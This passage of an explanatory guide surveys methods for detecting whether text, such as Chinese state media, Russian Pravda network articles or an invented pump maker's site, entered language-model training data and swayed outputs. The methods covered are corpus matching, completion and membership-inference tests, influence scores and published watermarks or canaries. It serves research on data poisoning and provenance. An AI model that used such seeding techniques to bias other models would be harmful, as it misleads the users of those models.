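Sentence *A* has 11 words and so seven five-word sequences, while *B* has 10 words and six sequences. They share a run of seven words, "Tarnbeck pumps cut water use by a", which contains three sequences. The similarity is 3/√(7 × 6), or about 0.46. If *B* had "diesel" instead of "water", the sentences would share no five-word sequence and the similarity would be 0, even though the wording would still be nearly the same.

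Waight and colleagues counted two documents as matched if their similarity was at least 0.2, which documents of equal length reach when they share a fifth of their sequences. The threshold is low because a saved web page often includes advertisements and other articles. By the formula, a page that contains an entire state article matches if it is up to 25 times as long as the article.

To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other, or both from a third. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 per cent and the other in 94.8 per cent. Both saw it more often at higher similarities, and they agreed on 88.2 per cent of all pairs. The check covered only the scripted newspaper articles, but the results would probably be similar for the app's articles, which are also news.

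Just over 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keywords, whereas documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Some of the keyword searches probably favoured official prose. One required "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session" to appear in the same document, and a page with all three is quite likely to be quoting an announcement.

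The 1.64 per cent is a share of documents, and most of the matched documents only partly overlap with a state article, so it is not the share of Chinese web text that the state wrote. It also leaves out paraphrases and any state media outside the two collections.

For comparison, the researchers looked for Chinese Wikipedia in the same corpus. Matched documents were 41 times as common as pages with Wikipedia web addresses. When the researchers instead matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles using the same 0.2 threshold, the ratio fell to about 12. The lower figure is fairer because it uses the same method for both and includes Wikipedia text copied by other sites.

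Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain, compared with 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents. The true share may be somewhat higher because the list of 3,383 news sites was incomplete. Still, the ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues conclude that official wording has spread widely across the Chinese internet. An AI company that removed every government and news site from its corpus would keep most of the matched documents. For the same reason, an investigator who counts only pages from the Tarnbeck domain may miss most of the text that originated there.

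### Russian and Chinese campaigns in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examines whether articles from the Pravda network are reaching training corpora, a question that audits of the network left open. DFRLab searched Common Crawl by web address for material from several influence campaigns. For most of the campaigns, it also gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the opening of a text to see whether the model would continue it word for word.

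| Material | In Common Crawl | Continued by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 items by November 2025 | Most of it is newer than the model |
| Article on Ukrainian "biolabs" by RT, Russia's state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without article text | No |
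| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One almost word for word |

A year before the count of 40,000, Common Crawl had held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. But a single monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000 articles, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab expects this material to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It might, particularly on topics with little other coverage, but a count of archived pages can't establish that. The count understates how much Pravda text Common Crawl holds, because it covers one site in a large network and omits copies of that site's articles elsewhere.

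The Glassbridge result shows why researchers should open the archived pages instead of just counting their addresses. The Glassbridge sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's bot doesn't run it, so the archive saved the layout of each page without the article. Press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript to load, so the archive saved their full text.

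DFRLab takes Llama's failure to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News as a sign that Meta's filters removed it from the training data. Llama might equally have trained on those pages without memorising them.

### Counting words and predicting answers

Once researchers can count how often a subject appears in the training data, they can test whether models behave differently on more common subjects. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that were more common in their training data. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer.

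The usual analysis is a regression. For each question *q*, a researcher counts the documents *n*(*q*) in which subject and answer occur together and fits

**log-odds of a correct answer = α + β log(1 + *n*(*q*))**

A positive β means that accuracy rises with the count. The relationship can be very strong. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models only on Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. The models answered 7.4 per cent of all the questions correctly, but 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

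A researcher could replace accuracy with favourability and look at many pump makers instead of many questions. The difficulty is that popular topics differ from obscure ones in many ways at once. A famous company has more articles in the open corpus, and also more in the licensed text, the synthetic text and the examples used in post-training. It may also make better pumps. Suppose a researcher studies 100 makers, half of them well known:

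| | Makers with a friendly website | Makers without one | Favourability in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known makers | 40 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Obscure makers | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |

In this invented example, the websites have no influence. Makers with a friendly website still average (40 × 5.0 + 10 × 4.0)/50 = 4.8, while makers without one average 4.2. The 0.6 difference comes entirely from popularity, and it disappears when the researcher compares well-known makers only with each other and obscure makers only with each other.

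A company's real popularity is harder to measure than a yes-or-no variable. Visits to its Wikipedia page are a reasonable proxy, but any error in the proxy leaves some of the confounding in place. Total mentions in the corpus are a riskier control because they include the friendly articles, so holding them constant may remove part of the effect under study.

### Loss correlations across models

Researchers can also compare many models on the same text without knowing what any of them trained on. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the loss of 90 open-weight models on text from 9,841 web domains. Loss is the average −log *p* that pretraining reduces, so a low loss means that the model predicts the text well. The researchers adjusted the loss for text length in bytes because models divide text into tokens differently.

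They then asked, for each domain, whether models with a lower loss also made fewer errors on a benchmark. With *y* for a model's error rate and *x* for its loss on domain *j*, the score is

**γ(*j*) = Σ sign(*yₖ* − *yₗ*) × (rank of *xₖ* − rank of *xₗ*)**

The sum runs over all pairs of models *k* and *l*. Each pair adds the number of places by which the loss of the model with more errors ranks above the other model's loss. A domain scores high when weak models have a high loss on it and strong models have a low one.

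Thrush and colleagues wanted to use the scores to choose training data, so they tested them by training new models on the best-scoring domains. Across eight benchmarks, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven ways of choosing data, compared with 3.75 for random choice. Only a hand-built filter with manual language selection did better, at 1.375. But the scores gave no benefit on a pool of data that others had already filtered heavily.

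The result on the filtered pool suggests why such correlations are weak evidence of influence. Every domain in that pool correlated positively with the benchmarks, between 0.23 and 0.33. Larger and better-trained models predict nearly all text better and also score higher on benchmarks, whatever they trained on. If models with a low loss on the Tarnbeck site also favour Tarnbeck, this may be because capable models have learned more about pump makers in general. A fairer measure would be each model's loss on the site minus its loss on similar advertising for other pumps, though a model could still predict the Tarnbeck text well because it was trained on independent reviews.

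Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how adding a domain to the corpus changes a model's loss, since nobody knows the corpora of the 90 models. Their retraining tests show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not which data made the original models behave as they do.

### Influence scores

When the weights and the training data are both public, a researcher can estimate the influence of a single document without retraining. The standard tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Let θ be the model's weights, and let *f* be the behaviour of interest, for example the log-probability of "Tarnbeck" after a question about which pump to buy. Let ℓ(*z*, θ) be the loss on training document *z*. Then

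**Influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)**

The term ∇ℓ is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on *z* would rise if each weight increased slightly. The minus sign is there because training on *z* pushes the weights the opposite way. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise that total loss. ∇*f* converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

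In a model with only one weight, suppose ∇ℓ is −0.2, *H* is 2 and ∇*f* is 0.4. The influence is −0.4 × ½ × (−0.2) = 0.04, so the document raised the log-probability of "Tarnbeck" by about 0.04.

This is a first-order estimate. It is based on the effect of giving the document slightly less weight in training and assumes that removing the document altogether would have a proportional effect. It also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large language models usually don't reach.

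Large models need further approximations, because *H* would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compresses the gradients and replaces *H* with an approximation that takes a single pass over the data. This let the researchers score all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The most influential passages for a fact did not always state it, though this mismatch shrank as the models grew.

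TracIn, another method, does not use *H*. It compares the gradients of the document and the behaviour at several checkpoints and adds up the results. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, also use checkpoints, but they measure how far each example moved the weights towards their final values. Literary text tended to contribute more early in training, and scientific and technical text more later on. On a small model, the checkpoint estimates correlated with exact step-by-step values at 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. This supports using checkpoints instead of every step, but it does not test whether removing the high-scoring text would change any particular answer.

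*MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that differentiates through the entire training run, so it accounts for every update instead of only the final weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the method's predictions of the effect of removing data as nearly perfect. But the calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, and it requires the exact data and training procedure, so it can't be used on a closed model. The measure of behaviour must also be differentiable, like the probability of a given answer, which rules out a judge model's rating from 1 to 7.

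Scores that take less compute have done worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. One possible reason is redundancy. If 5,000 articles on a site make the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a score near zero even though the whole set has a large effect. Adding up the 5,000 scores would then underestimate the site's influence.

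*Under the Influence* (2026) raises a problem similar to the popularity confound, which is that a document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. Earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check for this. For example, an article praising Tarnbeck might score well on a question about pumps because both concern irrigation, whatever the article says about the company. A researcher can test for this by scoring neutral irrigation articles of similar length and style. If they score as high as the Tarnbeck articles, the method is probably detecting the topic. If the Tarnbeck articles score clearly higher, they are good candidates for removal in a retraining experiment.

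## Testing whether a closed model was trained on a given text

If the Tarnbeck articles appear in several open corpora, a commercial model was probably trained on some of them too. Researchers can look for further evidence by giving the model the start of a sentence from the articles, which must be done with web search off. If the model completes the sentence correctly and the ending would be very hard to guess, its training data probably included that sentence or something very like it.

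### Completing phrases from state media

A completion test needs only generated text, so it works on almost any model. In the second of their six studies, Waight and colleagues used one to look for Chinese state media in the training data of five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, so random sentences from the state articles would have produced very few matches. The researchers instead looked for 20-word sequences that were common in state media and distinctive of it. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to predict which collection each document belonged to. This gave them 1,000 phrases typical of state media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX.

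They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, using the normalised edit distance:

**distance = characters inserted, deleted or replaced / length of the longer string**

An ending counted as memorised if its distance from the real one was below 0.4. Suppose the real ending is "cut water use by a third on small farms", which has 39 characters, and the model writes "fifth" instead of "third". Five characters change, so the distance is 5/39, or about 0.13, and the ending counts as memorised even though the model got the number wrong.

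The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the web phrases. Many of the web phrases were also stock text, such as notices that a site had reprinted an article without endorsing it.

The models sometimes refused to answer, and Claude in particular treated some prompts as too sensitive or as possible copyright infringement. On average, a model refused 63 state phrases and 40 web phrases. The researchers left refusals out of the rates, but counting 63 refusals as failures would lower a rate of 10 per cent only to about 9.4 per cent.

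A model might also complete a phrase because its ending is easy to predict. To check this, the researchers estimated the phrases' entropy, a measure of how uncertain the words are. The state phrases had higher entropy, so predictability does not explain why the models completed them at least as often as the web phrases.

This doesn't show how many state phrases a model would complete without having seen them. The models had probably trained on both kinds of phrase, so the web phrases are a benchmark for memorisation, not a sample of unseen text. Some of the matches were also loose. One original described countries that want to speed up their development while keeping their independence, and a model wrote that they want to develop while keeping their unique culture. This counted as a match, with a distance of 0.37, but a model familiar with official style might have written it without having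 seen the original. Official phrases coined after a model's training cutoff would make a good control group, because the model could complete them only by guessing.

Longer texts are harder to guess, and the rates fell with 30-word phrases, but the rate for state phrases remained higher on every model shown except GPT-3.5. The researchers also took one random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, and prompted the models with the first half. They counted 50 completions as memorised, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of these completions, equal to 0.4 per cent of the 6,499 passages.

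A few of these completions are hard to explain as guesses. Given the start of a report on an interest-rate cut in May 2015, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all supplied the new benchmark rates, 5.1 per cent for loans and 2.25 per cent for deposits. Others are much weaker evidence. In at least two passages, the second half largely repeats the first because the article opens with the same sentence as the photo caption before it. Claude 3 Sonnet completed only one passage, which was one of these. Its answer included the photographer's credit from the prompt, so it very likely just copied the prompt.

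The results make it very likely that these models were trained on text containing official Chinese wording. They are weaker evidence about where that text came from, because the same wording appears on many unofficial sites.

### The same test on newer models

The *Nature* article spent almost a year and a half in review. Its authors explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the companies had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the studies on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project website, lists ten: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and Qwen3-Max. Models again completed state phrases more often than web phrases, and newer and larger models had higher rates.

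The rise is hard to interpret because the method changed. Newer models often comment on the text before continuing it, so the researchers now search the whole answer for the stretch that best matches the real ending. They rescored the old answers the same way, but those were limited to 64 tokens and the new ones to 256, and a longer answer contains more stretches that might match by chance. They also told the new models to continue the text without comment. Comparing state and web phrases within each new model avoids these problems, since both kinds of phrase went through the same procedure.

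### Repeated attempts and missing words

A single completion can miss text that the model would reproduce on another try. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, sample many continuations of the same opening and measure how much of the real ending each one covers:

**coverage = words of the real ending inside a shared run of at least *L* words / all words of the real ending**

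Suppose a Tarnbeck article continues for 50 words after the prompt and *L* is 5. If one attempt shares a run of nine words and another of six with the real ending, its coverage is 15/50, or 0.3. The researchers then combine the attempts into one score, for instance by taking the highest coverage, which is appealing because a model rarely reproduces a long stretch of unseen text by chance. More attempts tended to improve the results.

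In membership tests like these, a text from the corpus is a member and any other text is a non-member. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags as members, and it depends on the score threshold the researcher sets. The AUC (area under the curve) measures accuracy across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

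On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia excerpts, the coverage method had an AUC of 0.64 with one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test. Hallinan and colleagues see this as a sign of better privacy protection. Such protection would make completion tests less useful to outsiders even if companies trained on the same text as before.

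Another test removes one surprising word from a passage and asks the model for it. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller model to find words that are hard to infer from context, such as a minor character's name. For book excerpts, it counts a passage as memorised if the tested model restores at least two such words. About 82 per cent of the passages flagged for GPT-4 came from the well-known books it had presumably trained on, compared with 57 per cent when the test asked GPT-4 to continue the passage.

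The tests had more difficulty with news articles. Ravichander and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 *New York Times* articles listed in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, and on 100 CNN articles too recent to be in the model's training data. The most precise version of the missing-word test skipped words that smaller models could guess. The precision and recall they report imply that it flagged 14 of the *Times* articles and 6 of the CNN articles. Without that filter, the test flagged 44 *Times* articles but also 24 from CNN. The continuation test did worse than guessing, flagging 50 *Times* articles and 57 from CNN.

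### Scores from token probabilities

When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can measure how well it predicts a text without waiting for it to reproduce anything. Takahashi and Ishihara (2025), in *Fast-MIA*, describe software that computes nine such tests. For a text of *T* tokens, the simplest score is the loss, the same quantity that pretraining reduces:

**loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | preceding tokens)**

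A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, but it may also mean that the text is easy to predict. Two other scores try to correct for this:

**Zlib = perplexity / compressed size of the text**

**Min-K% = average log *p* of the K per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities**

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Zlib divides the perplexity, or in many versions the loss itself, by the compressed size of the text. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so the division keeps repetition alone from making a text look like training data. Min-K% uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words and a text from the training data contains fewer.

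Take two invented five-token sentences, one that the model trained on and one that it did not:

| | In the corpus | Not in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.005 |
| Loss | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Compressed size | 40 bytes | 30 bytes |
| Zlib | 3.70/40 = 0.093 | 3.61/30 = 0.120 |
| Min-20% (the one least likely token) | log 0.2 = −1.6 | log 0.005 = −5.3 |

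The loss is slightly lower for the unseen sentence, so loss alone would give the wrong answer. The sentence from the corpus has a lower Zlib score and a Min-20% score closer to zero, so both of these measures give the right answer.

These scores are awkward to compute through commercial interfaces, even those that return probabilities, because the probabilities are usually for tokens the model generates, not for a text the researcher supplies. To score an existing article, a researcher might have to send a separate request for each token, and the article's actual next token may not be among the 20 candidates returned. Researchers mostly use these scores on open-weight models.

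### Tests that work without the model

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia excerpts from before 2017, and its non-members come from articles written after 2023. A program could separate many of them by looking for recent years and names, without using a language model. If a test of a language model also separates them, it may be picking up the same clues. For example, the model's loss is likely to be higher on an article about a 2024 election, regardless of which older articles it was trained on.

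The same problem would arise if a researcher compared old Tarnbeck articles with this year's, and the new ones all mentioned a pump launched in March. A model whose training ended in January would assign a low probability to the pump's name, so its loss would be lower on the old articles even if it had never been trained on the Tarnbeck site.

The usual check on a membership test is a blind baseline, a classifier that sees the texts but never queries the model. If it separates the groups about as well as the membership test does, the test's result is not evidence of training. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the date problem in WikiMIA and built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, which are similar in topic but still differ in date. The missing-word experiment had a similar weakness, since its *Times* and CNN articles differed in both publisher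 and date.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general objection. To prove that a model was trained on a text, someone has to show that the test result would be unlikely if it had not been. This requires knowing the test's null distribution, which is the distribution of scores from models not trained on the text. Outsiders have no such model, and without the full corpus they cannot identify suitable texts that were not in the training data either. Any other texts they use instead may not score as the text in question would have if the model had not been trained on it.

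Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound: inserted "canary" text, data watermarks and the extraction of training text from the model. The first two are sound when the owner picks the mark at random, because the unpicked marks then provide a valid null distribution for comparison. Extraction is sound because a model would almost never produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. This reasoning supports the interest-rate example more than the loosely matched ten-word endings.

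Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that only resemble training texts. They concluded that the tests can detect a memorised group but not which item in it the model trained on. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model also completed many exact sequences that were not in its training data. Failing to distinguish near copies could be a serious flaw in a copyright case, but it matters less in a study of influence, where the researcher mainly wants to know whether the model trained on Tarnbeck's claims in some form. Even so, a model trained on independent writing that resembles the site would produce the same result.

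### How well the scores work when the groups match

The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* measures how much of these tests' success remains once the two groups resemble each other. It relies on the public corpus of the OLMo 2 models, so its authors could check which texts were members. They built the groups as follows:

1. They took candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any in which 20 per cent or more of the 13-token sequences also occurred in the corpus.
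2. Where a quality filter had selected the training text, they chose non-members that had just missed the threshold and members that had just passed it.
3. They searched for the set of members whose word frequencies, and dates where available, best matched those of the non-members. The groups also had equal numbers of texts and nearly equal numbers of tokens.
4. They ran a blind baseline that used only word counts. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on all nine types of text, so it did no better than guessing.

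Zlib had the best AUC of the 18 membership tests then evaluated, at 0.68. The 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. One of these, ReCaLL, measures how a text's loss changes when other text comes before it. It averaged 0.53 on OLMo 2's pretraining text, whereas Takahashi and Ishihara had measured 0.91 on WikiMIA with a different model. The change of model may account for some of the drop, but the clues in WikiMIA are the more likely reason for most of it.

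Even 0.68 is too high an estimate for a site like Tarnbeck's, because specially written mathematics problems raised the average considerably. Zlib scored only 0.59 on the pretraining text. On ordinary web pages the more effective tests averaged 0.62, even though those pages typically occurred nine times in the corpus.

Detection improved only slightly with model size. The average AUC rose from 0.56 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The largest commercial models could behave differently, but nobody can run this comparison on them without their training corpora.

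Keeping the same non-members but choosing members at random, so that the groups no longer matched, changed AUCs by as much as 0.42, in unpredictable directions. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss score rose by 0.29 while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one, and researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

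### Pooling many articles

A score that says almost nothing about one article may still be informative about a thousand. Takahashi and Ishihara describe a growing shift towards testing whole collections, citing evidence that membership inference becomes effective only when researchers combine many documents. The test compares the suspected articles with held-out articles, which come from the same source but which the model cannot have trained on. For *n* articles in each group and a standard deviation *s*,

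**z = (average loss of held-out articles − average loss of suspected articles) / (*s* × √(2/*n*))**

Suppose the difference in average loss is 0.16 and *s* is 0.5. If the losses follow a bell curve, the AUC for single articles is 0.59. With 50 articles in each group, *z* is 1.6, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high in about one test in 18. With 500 in each group, *z* is 5.1, and the probability of getting a value at least that high by chance is below one in a million.

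The calculation treats the articles as independent, but if they all follow one template, 500 articles may carry little more information than a few dozen independent ones. A researcher can combine several scores, but should choose their weights on one half of the articles and run the test on the other. Otherwise the weights will partly fit chance differences.

The main practical problem is finding comparable held-out articles. Tarnbeck's rejected drafts might be worse written, and articles from after the model's training cutoff would differ in date. If such a difference alone raised the held-out articles' loss by 0.16, *z* would be 5.1 with 500 articles in each group, even if the model had never been trained on the published ones. Pooling articles averages out random noise but not this bias, so the biased result looks more certain. The best held-out set consists of finished articles that the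 publisher chose at random to keep offline. Few publishers have such a set, and someone who suspects a rival's website of influencing a model will hardly ever have one.

### What a positive result means

Even with a known false positive rate, the meaning of a positive result depends on how common members are among the texts tested. Let π be the share of the texts that were in the corpus, *t* the share of members that the test flags and *f* the false positive rate. Then

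**probability that a flagged text was in the corpus = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)**

In the WikiMIA evaluation by Takahashi and Ishihara, Min-20% flagged 22 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Applied to 10,000 articles, those rates would give:

| Articles that were in the corpus | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged articles that were in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
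| 5,000 | 1,100 | 250 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 220 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 | 22 | 495 | 4% |

So if a company's filters kept one Tarnbeck article in ten, two out of three flagged articles would be false alarms. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a test with an AUC of 0.59 would flag about 9 per cent of the articles that were in the corpus, and five out of six flagged articles would be false alarms.

A researcher can require a higher score to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more members. Searches of open corpora can help the researcher choose π. If most of the Tarnbeck articles remain in both CulturaX and a strictly filtered corpus, a larger π is reasonable for a commercial model, and a positive result is more likely to be correct.

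### Why a negative result does not show absence

At the rates in the table, the test misses 78 per cent of members. If an article had an even chance of being in the corpus, a negative result would lower that chance only from 50 to 45 per cent. Completion tests miss even more. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce about 1 per cent of its training data. If a test detects 1 per cent of members and never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance only from 50 to 49.7 per cent.

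Later changes to a model can also hide what it learned. The *Times* had supported its lawsuit with near-verbatim passages of its articles that GPT-4 had produced, but by May 2024 Ravichander and colleagues could no longer obtain exact copies. They suspect that further post-training or output filters were the reason. In either case, the original model could still have trained on the articles. A completion test would also miss a text if the model had trained only on reworded copies of it.

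A negative result is more informative if the same test succeeds on similar text that the model certainly trained on. With an open model, a researcher can take such text from the training corpus. With a closed model, the safest choices are famous texts such as old novels, but these appear so often on the web that a model may reproduce them easily but not a trade website it trained on only once.

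## Marking text before it is published

The tests described so far lack a fair comparison, because nobody outside the company knows how a model would score the Tarnbeck articles if it had never trained on them. A publisher can supply one by drawing a secret mark at random from a large set, putting it into the articles before they go online and keeping the rest of the set offline. A model that never trained on the articles would not systematically favour the published mark, so the scores on the unpublished marks show what to expect without training.

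Only someone who controls a text can mark it before it is published. A researcher who suspects that Tarnbeck's site is swaying chatbots cannot mark its pages, and nobody can mark articles that crawlers have already collected. The method suits cooperative publishers and researchers who publish their own text. Suppose that Tarnbeck's web editor agrees to help.

### Why a random draw gives a p-value

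Such marks come from privacy research, where they are called canaries. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes how researchers add some random strings to a model's training data and withhold others for comparison. Zhang, Das and colleagues set out the calculation for a published mark.

The editor draws one string from *N* equally likely ones and publishes it. Once the model is available, the editor measures its loss on all *N* strings and ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest. If the model never trained on the published string, its losses have nothing to do with the draw. They put the strings in some order, and the draw was equally likely to pick the string in any position. So, ignoring ties,

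**P(rank of the published mark ≤ *k*) = *k*/*N***

and a published mark in position *r* has a p-value of *r*/*N*. A nine-digit number allows a billion possible marks, too many to check, so the editor would compare the published one with a random sample of *M* others:

**p = (1 + number of unpublished marks with a loss at least as low) / (*M* + 1)**

If three of 999 unpublished marks have a lower loss than the published one, p is 4/1,000, or 0.004. With only 19 unpublished marks, the smallest possible p is 0.05, however well the model has memorised the published mark.

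This calculation needs only one model, because the probability comes from the editor's random draw. A model may predict one string unusually well without having trained on it, but this causes a false alarm only if the editor happened to draw that string.

The published mark must be chosen at random, so an article's rejected drafts cannot serve as the unpublished marks. Publishing the mark also must not change other text in the corpus. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than the other names, because reviews and fan pages use it too. A meaningless string that no human reader notices avoids this problem. In a study of influence, copying matters less, because text copied from the Tarnbeck site is part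 of what the researcher wants to trace.

### Kinds of mark

| Mark | What the publisher inserts | What detection needs | Filtering and deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | The same meaningless characters on many pages | Token probabilities | Short strings escape standard deduplication, but not a filter designed to find them |
| Lookalike letters | Letters from other alphabets that look the same | Token probabilities | Cleaning that restores ordinary letters removes them |
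| Copyright trap | An odd passage, repeated many times | Token probabilities | Deduplication can remove exact copies; slightly varied copies usually survive |
| Invented fact | Varied passages about something that does not exist | Token probabilities, or answers to questions | Survived standard and adversarial deduplication in a small test |
| Reworded copies | One of several machine-written versions of each page | Token probabilities | No repeated passage to remove |
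| Watermarked rewording | A machine-written version whose word choices follow a secret key | Generated text | No repeated passage to remove |
| Word pairs | Small edits that bring chosen words together | Generated text | No repeated passage; survived light editing |

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) studied random strings and lookalike letters as marks. In small models, marking more documents strengthened the signal up to about 200 documents. Beyond that, string length mattered more, because average loss varies less between unpublished strings when they are longer. Lookalike letters are invisible to readers, but they can stop search engines from matching words, which few commercial sites would accept. The marks also weakened one another when several publishers used lookalike letters independently.

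Copyright traps are named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers added to catch copyists. Repeating a trap helps a model memorise it, but also makes it easy for deduplication to find. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) tested traps that differ slightly from copy to copy. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC of the membership test only from 0.90 to 0.87.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They drew its country, meat, vegetable and fruit at random from lists, getting Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. Plain questions about the dish can then test whether a model was trained on those documents. If each list has 20 entries, a model that was not trained on any text about the dish has a (1/20)⁴, or one in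 160,000, chance of matching all four draws, whatever it tends to guess.

The researchers also ran deduplication filters over 10 million tokens of web text containing different marks. Exact matching removed about half of the repeated 100-token passages but missed ten-character random strings and the pie documents. A filter built specifically to find marks also caught the random strings and missed only the pie documents. The drawback of the pie documents is that the publisher has to put false statements online. Chatbots may find these through search, as happened with bixonimania, so the questions need to be put to a model without search.

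Rewording avoids both gibberish and falsehood. For STAMP, the method of Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, a language model rewrites each page several times. A secret key and the preceding words determine which words count as "green" at each position, and the rewriting model uses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Each version has its own key. The publisher puts one version online and later calculates, for each page,

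***d* = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the unpublished versions**

Comparing versions of the same page cancels out differences in topic and difficulty. A t-test then shows whether the average of *d* is below zero:

***t* = average of *d* / (standard deviation of *d* / √number of pages)**

With 1,000 pages, an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* is −3.2 and p is about 0.0008. Language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text, so comparing a human original with machine rewordings would be unfair. For this reason, all the versions are machine-written.

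This t-test can give too many false alarms. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, drew 1,000 sets of keys and applied STAMP to models that had never trained on the marked text. In one case the test raised a false alarm 15.8 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues had found no false alarms, but they had not redrawn the keys 1,000 times. The excess arises because one key applies to the whole collection. If that key happens to favour easy words, every page becomes slightly easier to predict, and the t-test counts each page as separate evidence.

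A publisher can avoid this by randomly choosing which version to publish, separately for each page. The p-value is the fraction of several thousand simulated repeats of that random choice in which the average of *d* is at least as low as the real one.

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which also rewords whole texts with a secret key but detects the mark in what the model writes. If a model was not trained on the marked text, on average half the words it generates should agree with the key. TRACE scores only positions where a second model is unsure of the next word, because a watermark rarely changes an obvious word. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on each of four sets of questions and answers, and all 12 p-values were 0.05 or lower, most far lower.

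### The word-pair method

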